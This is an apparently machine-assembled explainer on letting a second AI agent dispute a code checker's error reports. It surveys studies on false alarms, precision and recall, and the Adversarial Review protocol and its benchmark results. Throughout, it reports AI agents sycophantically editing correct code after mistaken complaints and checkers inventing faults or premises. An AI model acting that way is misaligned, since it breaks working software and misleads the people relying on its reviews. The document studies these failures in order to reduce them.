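# Letting a second AI agent dispute a checking agent's error reports in automated code generation

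## How a coding agent, a checking agent and a rebuttal fit together

In automated code generation, a program writes other programs. Today that program is usually a large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text and code to produce text on request. A coding agent can test the code it writes, whereas a model that answers once and stops cannot. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop to read and write files, run commands and tests, and look things up in documentation until it reaches its goal or a stopping condition ends the run.

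In many systems, one agent (the coder) writes or edits the program, and another (the checker) inspects it and flags faults. The checker is itself a language model, often the same one as the coder with different instructions, so it can miss real defects and can also raise false alarms, which are flags on sound code. Some systems therefore let the coder or another agent argue against a flag before anyone changes the code. This argument, called a rebuttal, also comes from a language model, so it can be wrong and lead the system to dismiss a real defect.

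### The one-way loop

The simplest arrangement has no rebuttal. The coder writes code, the checker reports errors, and the coder changes whatever the checker objected to. This repeats until the checker approves or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, built a loop of this kind for one common sort of fault. Programs import ready-made code from libraries by name, and fast-moving libraries keep changing the names. The researchers found 228 import errors in 84 of 100 model-generated Python files. The most common error was importing a real component from the wrong module, such as importing `ChatOpenAI` from `langchain.chat_models` when it is now in `langchain_openai`. Another 28 errors were hallucinations, in this case imports of things that had never existed. A hallucination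 is a confident claim that the code, the specification (the statement of what the program must do) or an actual run does not support.

An agent first works out which libraries a task needs, searches the web for their official documentation, and extracts the import lines and short usage examples. The coder writes a program from the request and this extract. A compilation module then compiles the program without running its logic, installs missing packages, compiles again and logs the results. The checker, which the paper calls the Validator, reads the log, compares the program's imports and library calls with the documentation extract, and judges whether the program does what the request asked for. Each error report it sends back contains a category, a location, a description of the mismatch and instructions for correcting it. The coder then regenerates only the affected parts.

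On 300 tasks, the loop between the agents raised the share of correct programs from 81% to 85% with GPT-5 and from 61% to 77% with Llama 3. Three other models gained 12 to 15 percentage points. A program counted as correct if it compiled and used its libraries properly, whether or not it did its job. Library errors fell by 38% to 55%, and the number of invented libraries fell from 28 to 11 with GPT-5 and from 48 to 21 with Llama 3.

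The coder in this loop has no way to reply that a flag is mistaken. Majdoub and colleagues also did not count how often the Validator flagged correct code, so their gains are net of any damage from false alarms.

*PairCoder* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same one-way structure, with a "Driver" that writes code and a "Navigator" that reviews it, mostly on models several years old. The Driver's objective has two terms, one for how well the code fits the task and one for how well it incorporates the latest feedback. When the feedback is wrong, these terms conflict, and the protocol has no step for deciding which should take priority. If the Navigator keeps asking for revisions, the agents swap roles, which restarts a stalled search but doesn't test whether the Navigator's complaints were correct.

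### Faults from a compiler and faults from reading

The Validator's flags rest on two different kinds of evidence. When the compiler rejects a line, it is applying the rules of the language, and anyone who compiles the same file in the same setup gets the same message. That leaves little to dispute, though an agent can still misread the message. "Module not found" may mean that the coder invented a package or only that nobody had installed it, so the compilation module tries to install it first.

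The Validator bases its other flags on what it reads. It infers from a documentation extract that an import path has moved, or from the request that the program leaves something out. Rebuttals are useful for these flags because a second reading might lead to a different conclusion.

Much of the checker's value also comes from these inferred faults. Majdoub and colleagues tested the system with DeepSeek-V3 as the model, removing one component at a time. The full system got 83% of programs right, compared with 81% without the compilation module and 78% without the Validator. Over 300 tasks, those drops come to roughly 6 and 15 programs. Models now write code that compiles most of the time, so compiling catches few faults. The margins are small and come from one model, but they suggest that removing the Validator to avoid false alarms, and relying on the compiler alone, would leave the system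 with fewer correct programs.

### What obedience costs

In a hypothetical case in the same pipeline, the coder correctly imports `ChatOpenAI` from `langchain_openai`, but the web search returned a page written before the class moved there. The Validator doesn't find this path in its extract of the page, so it flags the line and tells the coder to restore the old one. The coder complies and breaks a working program. The log may show that `langchain_openai` installed and imported without trouble, which a rebuttal would cite as evidence. In the next round, the import matches the outdated page, so the Validator has no reason to flag the error.

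Checkers make up premises like this on real projects. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of how developers answer automated review comments, describes a reviewing agent that claimed a change had removed required Java setup steps and would break the build. The developer replied that the steps had never existed. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models given precise task descriptions frequently judged correct code to fail its requirements.

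*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested code review without a rebuttal step. One model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and a second model read each solution and submitted a final version without running any code. The first model could not respond, so the reviewer's changes took effect automatically. When Codex GPT-5.5 reviewed drafts by Claude Opus 4.7, the pass rate on hidden tests fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because the review repaired 3 failing programs but broke 13 working ones. With the roles swapped, the pass rate rose from 71.6% to 89.7%, with 26 repairs and 5 breakages. Part of the difference is that Claude was the stronger model on these problems. But Codex also had only 10 failing drafts to repair and 106 working ones it could break, while Claude had 33 failing drafts to repair.

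Coding agents often give in to complaints even when nothing forces them to. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026), a simulated user complained about correct work without naming a failing case. On one coding benchmark, agents edited files after 56% to 80% of these complaints, depending on the model. Most of those edits did no measurable harm. For the two models with both edit and breakage rates on that benchmark, 5% and 8% of the mistaken complaints led to a broken requirement. A checker's flag, which gives a location and a reason, is probably harder to dismiss than a bare complaint, but this experiment doesn't test that.

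Outside criticism can still be useful. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of twenty successive requests, where an unnoticed mistake becomes the base for everything after it. Agents asked to review could barely tell correct work from incorrect work. But a single external message that the work was wrong recovered part of the lost performance, while a fresh start without the message did not. A system that discarded all flags would therefore lose useful feedback.

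### Three ways to contest a flag

The simplest design lets the coder defend its own work. *GenoMAS* (2025), a system whose agents write programs to analyse genomic data, does this with a few lines of instruction. The coder is told that the reviewer's feedback is generally reliable but may contain errors or impractical suggestions, and that it should revise where it agrees and "retain the original code where you do not". The coder makes the final decision, and the system needs no extra agent. However, the misunderstanding that caused a defect can also lead the coder to argue for keeping it.

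An agent that is allowed to reject error reports will also sometimes reject correct ones. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents changed the code anyway in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling the model Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce the bug first, and to leave the code alone if the bug was gone, raised its share of correct refusals from 65% to 80.5%. But when the earlier fix was faulty or incomplete and every case still needed work, the same instruction lowered the share of cases in which the model made any edit from 29.3% to 18.7%.

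A second design adds a separate agent to audit the checker's error reports. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), the checker reviews the code, a fresh agent challenges the review, and the checker revises it in response, for up to five rounds. Neither agent wrote the code, and the coder edits it only after they finish. This can remove a false alarm before the coder acts on it. The exchange ends when the two agree, but two language models can agree on something false.

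Alternatively, a third agent can judge the dispute. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the coder proposes a solution and argues for it, and the checker says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then rules the whole solution correct or incorrect, rather than ruling on each flag. Unlike the audit, this design produces a decision even when the coder and checker never agree. However, the judge sees only the problem, the solution and the arguments. It still has to check the arguments against the code, and if it only summarises them, the third agent adds little.

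### The four outcomes

Whichever design a system uses, a flag is either genuine or false, and the contest either upholds it or withdraws it.

| | Flag upheld | Flag withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine flag** | The coder gets a real defect to repair. | A real defect stays in the code. The contesting agent hallucinated. |
| **False flag** | The coder changes sound code. The checker hallucinated. | Sound code stays as it was. The checker hallucinated, and the contest caught it. |

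In the top right cell, the checker was right, and the agent that argued against its flag made the unsupported claim. Qiu and Gill describe the reverse case. Their checker approved a piece of code, and the auditing agent raised a concern that the researchers later confirmed by hand. The checker answered confidently without citing any code, the auditing agent gave in, and the bug was dropped from the review. Identifying which agent hallucinated therefore requires checking which claim lacked support, whatever the agents' roles. If a judge upholds a false flag despite the contesting agent's correct objection, the checker invented the fault and the judge endorsed it.

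In some disputes, the coder and the checker disagree without either one hallucinating. If the specification never mentions empty input, the checker may say the program must handle it and the coder may disagree, and both readings are reasonable. Resolving the dispute requires an oracle, which is a source that determines the correct behaviour, such as a trusted test or a reference implementation.

The table does not cover defects that nobody flags. Monperrus notes that a human reviewer who is unsure about a change will typically say so, while a language model may silently approve it. The contesting agent cannot bring such a defect to light, because it only disputes errors that have already been flagged.

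Bui uses a similar grid but fills it in by looking at the code afterwards. A "false reversal" is a requirement that held before a mistaken complaint and fails after it, and a "missed correction" is a real fault that remains after a valid complaint. This difference matters when comparing results. If a coder accepts a mistaken complaint and makes a pointless edit that leaves everything working, that is a bad outcome in the table above but not a false reversal.

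The usual statistical terms are even more confusing because their meanings vary between papers. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* uses "false positive" for a flag on a problem that doesn't exist. Elasky and colleagues use it for a judge's approval of a wrong solution, which is nearly the reverse. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* calls the rejection of correct code a "false negative". The terms "false alarm" and "missed defect" avoid this ambiguity.

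### What a contest does to the numbers

Precision is the share of a checker's flags that point to real defects, and recall is the share of real defects that the checker flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low whenever either one is low. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1, which averages the F1 for "correct" verdicts with the F1 for "incorrect" ones, so that a judge can't score well by approving everything.

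An invented example shows how a contest moves these figures. Of 100 programs, 20 are defective. The checker flags 90% of the defective programs and 30% of the sound ones, one flag per program, which gives 18 genuine flags and 24 false alarms. A contest then removes 75% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of the genuine flags. (The fractions below are averages over many such batches.)

| | Before the contest | After the contest |
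|---|---|---|
| Genuine flags | 18 | 16.2 |
| False alarms | 24 | 6 |
| Missed defects | 2 | 3.8 |
| Precision | 43% | 73% |
| Recall | 90% | 81% |
| F1 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

The gain in precision depends on how well the contest separates genuine flags from false ones. It keeps 90% of genuine flags and 25% of false ones, which multiplies the ratio of genuine to false flags by 3.6 (0.9/0.25), from 0.75 to 2.7. If the contesting agent removed half of each kind instead, precision would stay at 43% and half the genuine flags would be lost.

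F1 rises here, but it doesn't account for how much harm each error does. Suppose the coder repairs every defect behind a genuine flag that survives, and breaks a share *q* of the sound programs it edits because of false alarms. Then 2 + 24*q* programs end up defective without the contest, and 3.8 + 6*q* with it, so the contest leaves fewer defective programs only if *q* is above 0.1. In Bui's interactive coding tests, agents without special protection broke between 0% and 21% of the requirements that mistaken complaints had targeted, depending on the model and the setting. Those rates fall on both sides of the 10% threshold, though the comparison is rough because they count requirements, not programs. The calculation also leaves out the time spent on harmless but pointless edits, and it covers only a single pass; repeated attempts change the result.

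The value of a rebuttal depends on how good the coding agent is. If only 5 of the 100 programs are defective, the same checking agent raises 4.5 genuine flags and 28.5 false alarms, and its precision drops below 14%. The same rebuttal process lifts precision to 36% but raises missed defects from 0.5 to 0.95. It then prevents more defects than it lets through if acting on false alarms would break more than about one in fifty of the sound programs wrongly flagged.

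## Checkers that reject correct code and accept wrong criticism

The worked example above assumed that the checker flags 30% of correct programs and that the dispute step removes three quarters of those false alarms. Experiments suggest that 30% is realistic for short functions and a simple prompt, and that the rate can be much higher. Three quarters looks optimistic, because when 14 language models audited criticism of student code, most caught less than a quarter of the wrong criticism.

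### Judging code against a written requirement

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models programming tasks in plain English, each with a correct solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement, without letting them run anything. The more than 700 tasks came from three public collections: HumanEval and MBPP, which contain short Python exercises with reference solutions, and QuixBugs, a small set of algorithms with known bugs and their corrections. Answering with just yes or no, GPT-4o accepted only 52.4% of the correct HumanEval solutions, Gemini 2.0 Flash 59.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 78.0%.

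A model that approves every program gets full marks on a test with only correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, by the same researchers, pairs each solution with a buggy version, for a total of over 1,400 programs, and tests five models on them. The paper uses "false negative" for correct code that a model rejects and "false positive" for buggy code that it accepts.

Each model checked programs under three prompts. *Direct* required only a yes or no. *Direct + Explain* also required a short reason. *Full* required a specific explanation and then corrected code if the answer was no. The table gives the results for MBPP, the largest collection. Each cell shows the share of correct programs that the model rejected, followed by the share of buggy programs that it accepted.

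| Model | Direct | Direct + Explain | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% / 3.7% | 74.1% / 0% | 87.9% / near 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% / 10.3% | 35.1% / 11.1% | 39.6% / 7.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 58.5% / 6.6% | 55.7% / 6.9% | 62.3% / 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% / 3.6% | 91.9% / 0.4% | 88.2% / 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 60.9% / 5.3% | 47.8% / 7.1% | 74.3% / 4.3% |

All five models rejected more correct programs under *Full* than under *Direct*, though the increase was small for Gemini and Claude, and Mistral became more lenient when it had to explain its verdict without offering a fix. GPT-4o had the largest increase. Under *Full*, it rejected 19 more buggy programs than under *Direct*, but also 267 more correct ones, about 14 for each additional bug caught. Half the programs were buggy by design. If only one in five were buggy, as in the worked example, 40% of the programs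 GPT-4o rejected under *Direct* would actually be buggy, compared with 22% under *Full*.

Checkers accepted buggy code more often on QuixBugs, where Mistral accepted 40% of it with each of the two shorter prompts. QuixBugs is so small that a single program changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

These rates are rough. On HumanEval with the *Direct* prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of correct solutions in the 2025 experiment and 26.2% in the 2026 one. With *Full*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected 36.0% of correct solutions in the main 2026 run and 46.0% in a later run for the same paper. Some rejections may also be reasonable where the requirement is ambiguous. All five models are now at least a generation old.

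### Why a request for repairs produced more rejections

The researchers attribute the increase to "over-correction", in which requiring a model to justify its answer and then patch the code biases it toward treating the code as faulty.

In *Full*, the verdict comes first, then the explanation, then the fix. Because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end, the written explanation can't have caused a rejection. Only the instructions differed. Both later steps in *Full* begin with "If your answer was NO", which leaves nothing to do after a yes and probably makes "no" look like the expected answer. That can't be the only cause, though, because *Direct + Explain* required a reason for either answer and GPT-4o's rejections on MBPP still doubled. The researchers also allow that a longer prompt may change the standard the model applies, for instance by encouraging complaints about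 best practice.

The two remedies that Jin and Chen tried in 2025 fit this account. Both prompts ask for the analysis before the verdict and no longer ask for a fix. In the first, the model lists what the requirement obliges the code to do, marks each obligation as satisfied or not, and then decides. In the second, it summarises what the program should do, separately describes what the code does, and compares the two. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct HumanEval solutions rose from 52.4% to 72.0% with the list of obligations and to 85.4% with the comparison. Results on MBPP were mixed. The list lowered GPT-4o's rate from 63.7% to 48.3%, and the comparison lowered Gemini's from 66.5% to 62.5%. These trials used only correct code, so the gains might also reflect greater leniency, and the trials did not measure how many bugs the new prompts would miss.

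### What a rebuttal would have to answer

The 2026 experiment also sorted 4,190 rejections of correct code by the reason given. In 48.2% of them, the stated reason was faulty logic or a missing step, often with no example of an input that would make the code fail. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13.2% on a boundary mistake that wasn't in the code (such as claiming that `<` should be `<=`), and 11.7% on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

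A contesting agent can answer most of these error reports simply, by demanding an input for which the code gives the wrong output or asking which sentence of the specification contains the requirement. The researchers recommend including the same demands in the checker's own instructions.

A checker's explanation sometimes contradicts its verdict. This happened 61 times with GPT-4o, and in 93% of those cases it rejected the code even though its explanation supported accepting it. Gemini contradicted itself 147 times, but in 88% of those cases it approved the code while describing a defect, which leaves no error report for a second agent to dispute.

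However, when the models correctly rejected buggy code, they named the right kind of fault in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the collection. They described the symptom properly in 91% to 100%, which is easy when the symptom is "incorrect output". In one example, a digit-counting loop ran `while n != 12`. The model correctly reported that the function returned wrong counts but attributed them to missing logic, when the fault was a wrong value in the condition. A contesting agent could show that no logic was missing and get the report dismissed, leaving the bug in place. Refuting the reason for a flag is therefore weaker evidence than showing that the code works. A reviewer that names something other than the tested fault may also have found a real defect, as *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) points out.

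### Running the proposed repair

The remedy in the 2026 paper gives up on wording and uses the checker's own fix as evidence. When a model rejects a program and supplies a corrected version, a filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. There are four main outcomes:

- Both versions pass and behave alike. The repair was unnecessary, so the filter overturns the rejection.
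- The original passes and the "corrected" version fails. The repair did damage, and the filter overturns the rejection here too.
- The original fails and the correction passes. The rejection stands.
- Both fail. The filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the model judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests in view. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

Averaged over the five models under *Full*, rejections of correct code fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Average acceptance of buggy code rose slightly, from 3.7% to 4.6% on HumanEval and from 14.5% to 16.5% on QuixBugs, whose tests are often shallow.

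This test favours the filter, because it had the benchmark's tests, which the reference solutions already pass. A team with tests that good could run them on the original program and would not need the dispute. The result does show that most of these flags did not correspond to any faulty behaviour. The remaining rejections are harder to explain, since the code was correct and passed the trusted tests. Some presumably come from generated tests that were stricter than the task required.

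### Auditors that approve wrong criticism

An agent that disputes an error report is judging criticism rather than code, and the evidence suggests that models lean towards approving criticism. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then had all 14 mark each piece of feedback "valid" or "invalid". People labelled the feedback from six of the models, which took about 200 hours. Around 7.5% of it was invalid, either because the suggestion was wrong or because it referred to code that the student's program did not contain.

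As validators, most models approved more than 96% of valid feedback (the true-positive rate). The models typically rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback (the true-negative rate). Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. Overall accuracy obscures the bias because 92.5% of the feedback in this data was valid. A validator that approves everything is therefore right 92.5% of the time, and one with rates of 96% and 25% is right about 91% of the time.

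Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest rate, but approved only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest.

Putting these rates into the earlier example shows how little a typical auditor would achieve:

| Auditor | Genuine flags left | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 24 | 43% |
| One model with rates of 96% and 25% | 17.3 | 18 | 49% |
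| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.1 | 11.2 | 57% |

The contest imagined earlier reached 73%. That result applies only loosely to checkers that reject correct code, because every student program was broken. Invalid feedback misidentified the fault, and a validator might find it easier to dismiss a complaint about code that works.

### Vetoes and calibration

A majority vote among the validators doesn't correct the bias, because most of them share it. The vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues instead count an item as invalid if at least 4 of the 14 validators mark it "invalid".

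Agreeable validators rarely object, so an objection is informative. They object to 4% of valid items and 25% of invalid ones. But because valid items outnumber invalid ones by about twelve to one, a lone objection is right only about a third of the time, so the veto requires several. The veto is also less affected by missing answers, which mattered because 9.7% of the validators' outputs were unusable. A missing vote has no effect under the veto, but it counts against the feedback under a rule that requires eight "valid" votes.

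With a threshold of four votes, the panel approved 95.5% of valid feedback and rejected 30.9% of invalid feedback. In the worked example, that would leave 17.2 genuine flags and 16.6 false alarms, a precision of 51%, and take fourteen times the work of one auditor. Choosing the threshold also required human labels.

Shared blind spots limit what any vote can catch. If 14 validators each independently caught a quarter of the invalid items, about 2% of those items would get past all 14. If each caught only 15%, about 10% would. In fact, more than a quarter of the invalid items got past every validator.

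The calibration method gives up on individual items and corrects the totals. Suppose that a share *g* of a model's feedback is valid, and that a validator approves a share *v⁺* of valid feedback and rejects a share *v⁻* of invalid feedback. The share it approves overall is then

*P* = *g·v⁺* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *v⁻*)

The researchers observed *P* for all 196 pairings of feedback writer and validator, and fitted the 42 unknowns: one *g* for each writer, and a *v⁺* and a *v⁻* for each validator. Approval rates alone don't determine these values, because a good writer with strict validators can have similar rates to a poor writer with lenient ones. The fit therefore adds a penalty for departing from known human labels, with the heaviest weight on *v⁻*. Without any labels, the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback was 15.8 percentage points. Labels for five writers reduced it to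 1.2, compared with 2.8 for the best veto.

Solving for *g* shows why a low *v⁻* does so much damage:

*g* = (*P* − 1 + *v⁻*) / (*v⁺* + *v⁻* − 1)

With *v⁺* at 0.96 and *v⁻* at 0.25, the denominator is 0.21, so each percentage point of approval moves the estimate by almost five points. An approval rate of 93% implies that 86% of the feedback is valid, while an approval rate of 95% implies that 95% is valid. An operator could use this to estimate a checker's precision, and so how much might be gained by contesting its flags, but not to decide which flag to withdraw.

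### Two agents with the same wrong date

Agents can also agree because they share knowledge that doesn't apply. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied changes to instruction files, the plain-text files such as `AGENTS.md` that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. No compiler or test suite can check a rule written in English. Three review agents (Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code) reviewed 446 past changes with access to the whole repository but not the web. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 valid concerns about these changes. Codex raised 1.3% of them, Claude Code 3.2% and OpenCode 3.9%. These percentages don't count valid points that no human had raised.

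The agents also made mistakes. OpenCode praised the same part of one file's folder structure that a human had marked as wrong. A human checking a file for Microsoft's Azure tools for Java had confirmed that Java 21 was the current long-term-support release, the kind that vendors maintain for years. Codex and Claude Code both objected that Java 25 was the latest and told the author to update.

Java 25 is a real version, although Yang and colleagues describe this case as two model families inventing it. Reinhold (2025), in *Java 25 / JDK 25*, announced its release on 16 September 2025, and by the end of that year Microsoft (2025) was calling it the newest long-term-support version. Most likely, the change was made before the release and the agents judged it by what they had learned since. The flag was still a false alarm for that file at that time, and any contesting agent with similar training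 might have upheld it. Comparing the date of the change with the release date would have settled the matter. Yang and colleagues present the case as an illustration and don't estimate how common such errors are.

### Is it the task or the model?

An over-strict checker reports errors in correct code, and an auditor that tends to accept wrong criticism would let most of those reports stand. The pipeline's operator might then take the auditor's approval as confirmation that the errors are real.

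A tendency to accept what the prompt implies could explain both results. The *Full* prompt includes a place for a repair, which suggests that the code needs one. The validators in the student study saw a program known to be broken, its failing tests, a corrected version, and criticism attributed to a teaching assistant, although the prompt warned that the criticism might be invalid. GPT-4o, which was used in both experiments, rejected over a third of the correct MBPP programs even under the mildest prompt and was on the panel that accepted most invalid feedback.

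*Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) gives direct evidence of such a habit in the detection of "code smells", patterns that suggest poor design. Changing only the prompt's wording flipped 40% to 72% of two models' verdicts. When the prompt included a claim that the code had already passed an automated analysis, the models accepted this, and for some smells they found none of the real cases.

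But even on the same task, some models lean towards approving code and others towards rejecting it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ten current models reviewed the same 2,180 implementations with the same information. Four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6 rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026), an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, leaned slightly towards approval, with 23% false positives (wrong code accepted) and 16% false negatives (correct code rejected). A model's leaning therefore depends on both the model and the wording of the task, so a team can't infer how a model will behave as an auditor from how it behaves as a checker. The team has to test the auditor on flags it already knows to be right or wrong.

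A checker's leaning toward rejecting or accepting code is easier to fix than an inability to tell correct code from wrong code. One measure of that ability is the share of wrong code that a model rejects minus the share of correct code that it rejects, which is zero for a model that guesses. GPT-4o scored 0.60 on MBPP under *Direct*, so it could tell good code from bad but was too strict, which a better prompt or a veto rule can adjust. None of the ten models in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* scored above 0.15, so making them less strict would only replace false alarms with missed defects.

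Checkers may judge more accurately when they gather more evidence. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) tests whether a model can tell a technically correct review comment from a plausible but wrong one, using 1,199 cases built from real code changes. On the test portion, the general-purpose model GLM-5.3 judged about 70% correctly. Sentinel, an agent trained to search the repository for evidence before judging, reached 76.6%, compared with about 57% for its base model. Some of that gain comes from training rather than the added evidence, and Sentinel still misjudged almost a quarter of the comments.

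## Adversarial Review: a second agent audits the reviewer's findings

The auditors in the student study gave one verdict on each piece of criticism, and nobody replied to them. In August 2026, Qiu and Gill published a protocol in which the checker and a contesting agent answer each other, and the checker must defend its error reports before the coder acts on any of them. The first version produced reviews that scored lower than those of a single checker working alone. The change that raised the score depends on how the agents are allowed to disagree.

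### An argument over frozen code

The protocol runs in five steps:

1. The coder writes a version of the program and keeps a log of its changes.
2. The checker reads the program and the original request, then writes a review. It looks for bugs, edge cases and errors of logic, and ends with an approval or a one-line summary of the worst problem.
3. A fresh contesting agent, with no memory of earlier exchanges, reads the same material and the review. It asks which flags are spurious and which real bugs the checker missed, and ends with "agree" or "disagree".
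4. After a disagreement, the checker answers with a revised review and the contesting agent judges that one. This continues until they agree, for at most five rounds.
5. The coder receives the agreed review and edits the program. The new version then goes through the same process.

Nobody edits the code while the checker and the contesting agent argue, so they can't hide a disagreement by rewriting the program. The coder takes no part in the argument. On the programming tasks, it is only told to rewrite its code to address the review, so it can't object if the other two agents misread the specification in the same way.

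The second agent is also asked about missed bugs, so it can report defects the checker overlooked as well as dispute the checker's findings. It can also add false alarms of its own.

The process ends only when the checker finds no flaw in its first review and the contesting agent agrees at once. Any argument sends the code back to the coder. If the checker raises a single false alarm and the contesting agent refutes it, the coder is still asked to revise sound code that both agents now accept. Qiu and Gill chose this rule deliberately, because they believe code that provokes any debate isn't ready. The rule reduces the benefit of a contest, since sound code may still be changed after a false alarm is refuted.

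### Results on three benchmarks

Qiu and Gill compared the protocol with five others, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *zero-shot*, the coder writes the program once. In *Self-Refine*, it criticises its own program and revises it. Two other methods add one or two independent checkers, and the coder then edits the program once.

*MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the largest rival to Adversarial Review, is modelled on academic peer review. Three reviewers judge the work without seeing each other's comments, a meta-reviewer weighs their reports and accepts or rejects the work, and the author revises it after a rejection. On multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, MARS roughly matched the accuracy of open debate between agents with about half the tokens, the fragments of text by which providers measure usage. In Qiu and Gill's coding version, the coder revises a rejected program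 using the meta-reviewer's suggestions, so it has no more chance to defend its work than in Adversarial Review.

The first benchmark, LiveCodeBench, supplied 105 programming-contest problems, 57 of them hard. SWE-PRBench supplied 100 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, and tested only the reviews. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects and uses hidden tests to check whether an agent's change resolves each one.

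| Method | LiveCodeBench, all | LiveCodeBench, hard | SWE-PRBench, F1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 77% | 35 of 57 | – | 71.6% |
| Self-Refine | 77% | 35 of 57 | – | – |
| One checker | 77% | 36 of 57 | 0.495 | – |
| Two checkers | 75% | 34 of 57 | 0.503 | – |
| MARS | 82% | 39 of 57 | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Adversarial Review, original | 87% | 43 of 57 | 0.457 | 75.2% |
| Adversarial Review, repaired | – | – | 0.533 | – |

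The paper's text says MARS scored 85% on LiveCodeBench and solved 43 hard problems. The figures above come instead from the paper's results table, which also fits the text's statement that MARS scored five points above zero-shot and five below Adversarial Review. Almost all the difference in scores on this benchmark comes from the hard problems. The percentages imply that zero-shot solved 46 of the 48 other problems and Adversarial Review solved all 48.

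The protocol ran in a looser form on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read a text file describing the protocol and launched the checker and the contesting agent itself. It also had to write a plan and put it through the same argument before editing any code. Zero-shot and MARS had no planning phase, so part of the gain may come from planning.

Adversarial Review used about 4.5 times as many tokens as zero-shot on these issues and solved 18 more of them. Zero-shot used the tokens of about 1.4 attempts for each issue it solved, while Adversarial Review used the tokens of roughly 97 zero-shot attempts for each additional one. Qiu and Gill observe that no method they tested solved more issues than Adversarial Review with fewer tokens, but this is true of any method that scores highest, however many tokens it uses.

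### How much of the lead could be chance

Language-model agents give different results from run to run, even at the setting that should make them repeatable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. At that median, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2).

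Qiu and Gill estimate that a full run takes over 300 hours, and they report one score per method. Adversarial Review leads zero-shot by 3.6 points, or 1.7 standard deviations. Two identical agents would differ by at least that much about one time in eleven. A gap of at least 2.6 points, Adversarial Review's lead over MARS, would occur more than one time in five. The one-point gap between MARS and zero-shot could easily be due to chance.

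These estimates use noise levels measured on weaker models than Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the standard deviation were 0.7 points, the lowest that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, chance would not easily explain the lead over zero-shot. They calculate that reliably detecting a two-point gain at the median noise level takes about nine runs of each agent.

We can make a rough estimate of run-to-run variation on LiveCodeBench from how often tasks change outcome between identical runs. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, reports that 11.5% of tasks flipped between pass and fail across two identical runs of one model, and 12.7% with another. At 12%, about 13 of the 105 LiveCodeBench problems would flip. If each flip is equally likely to help or hurt, the net change has a standard deviation of √13, or about 3.6 problems.

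Adversarial Review solved 5 more problems than MARS, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chance would rarely produce its 10-problem lead over zero-shot. That lead is significant at the 5% level in an exact test if no more than about 20 problems changed outcome between the two methods, but Qiu and Gill don't report how many did. The results for the four methods from zero-shot to two checkers are too close to tell apart.

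The gain over zero-shot on LiveCodeBench is probably real, but the contest may not have caused it. With one or two checkers, the coder edits once. MARS allows two rounds of review and revision, and Adversarial Review keeps going after every disagreement. These two methods did better than the others, and they are also the only ones that let the coder revise repeatedly. Qiu and Gill write that removing the contesting agent turns their protocol into the single-checker method, but the repeated edits would also have to be removed. They don't include a comparison with a single checker allowed the same number of revisions. They also describe building the protocol step by step on these same 105 problems, which favours the last step.

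### Marking reviews against human comments

SWE-PRBench bears more directly on false alarms, since the agents only review and nobody edits. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, collected 350 pull requests from 65 projects, with the comments that human reviewers had left on them. A judge model, GPT-5.2, compares an AI reviewer's comments with the human ones and gives each a label:

- *Confirmed*: a human raised the same underlying problem in the same area of the code, and it calls for the same kind of change.
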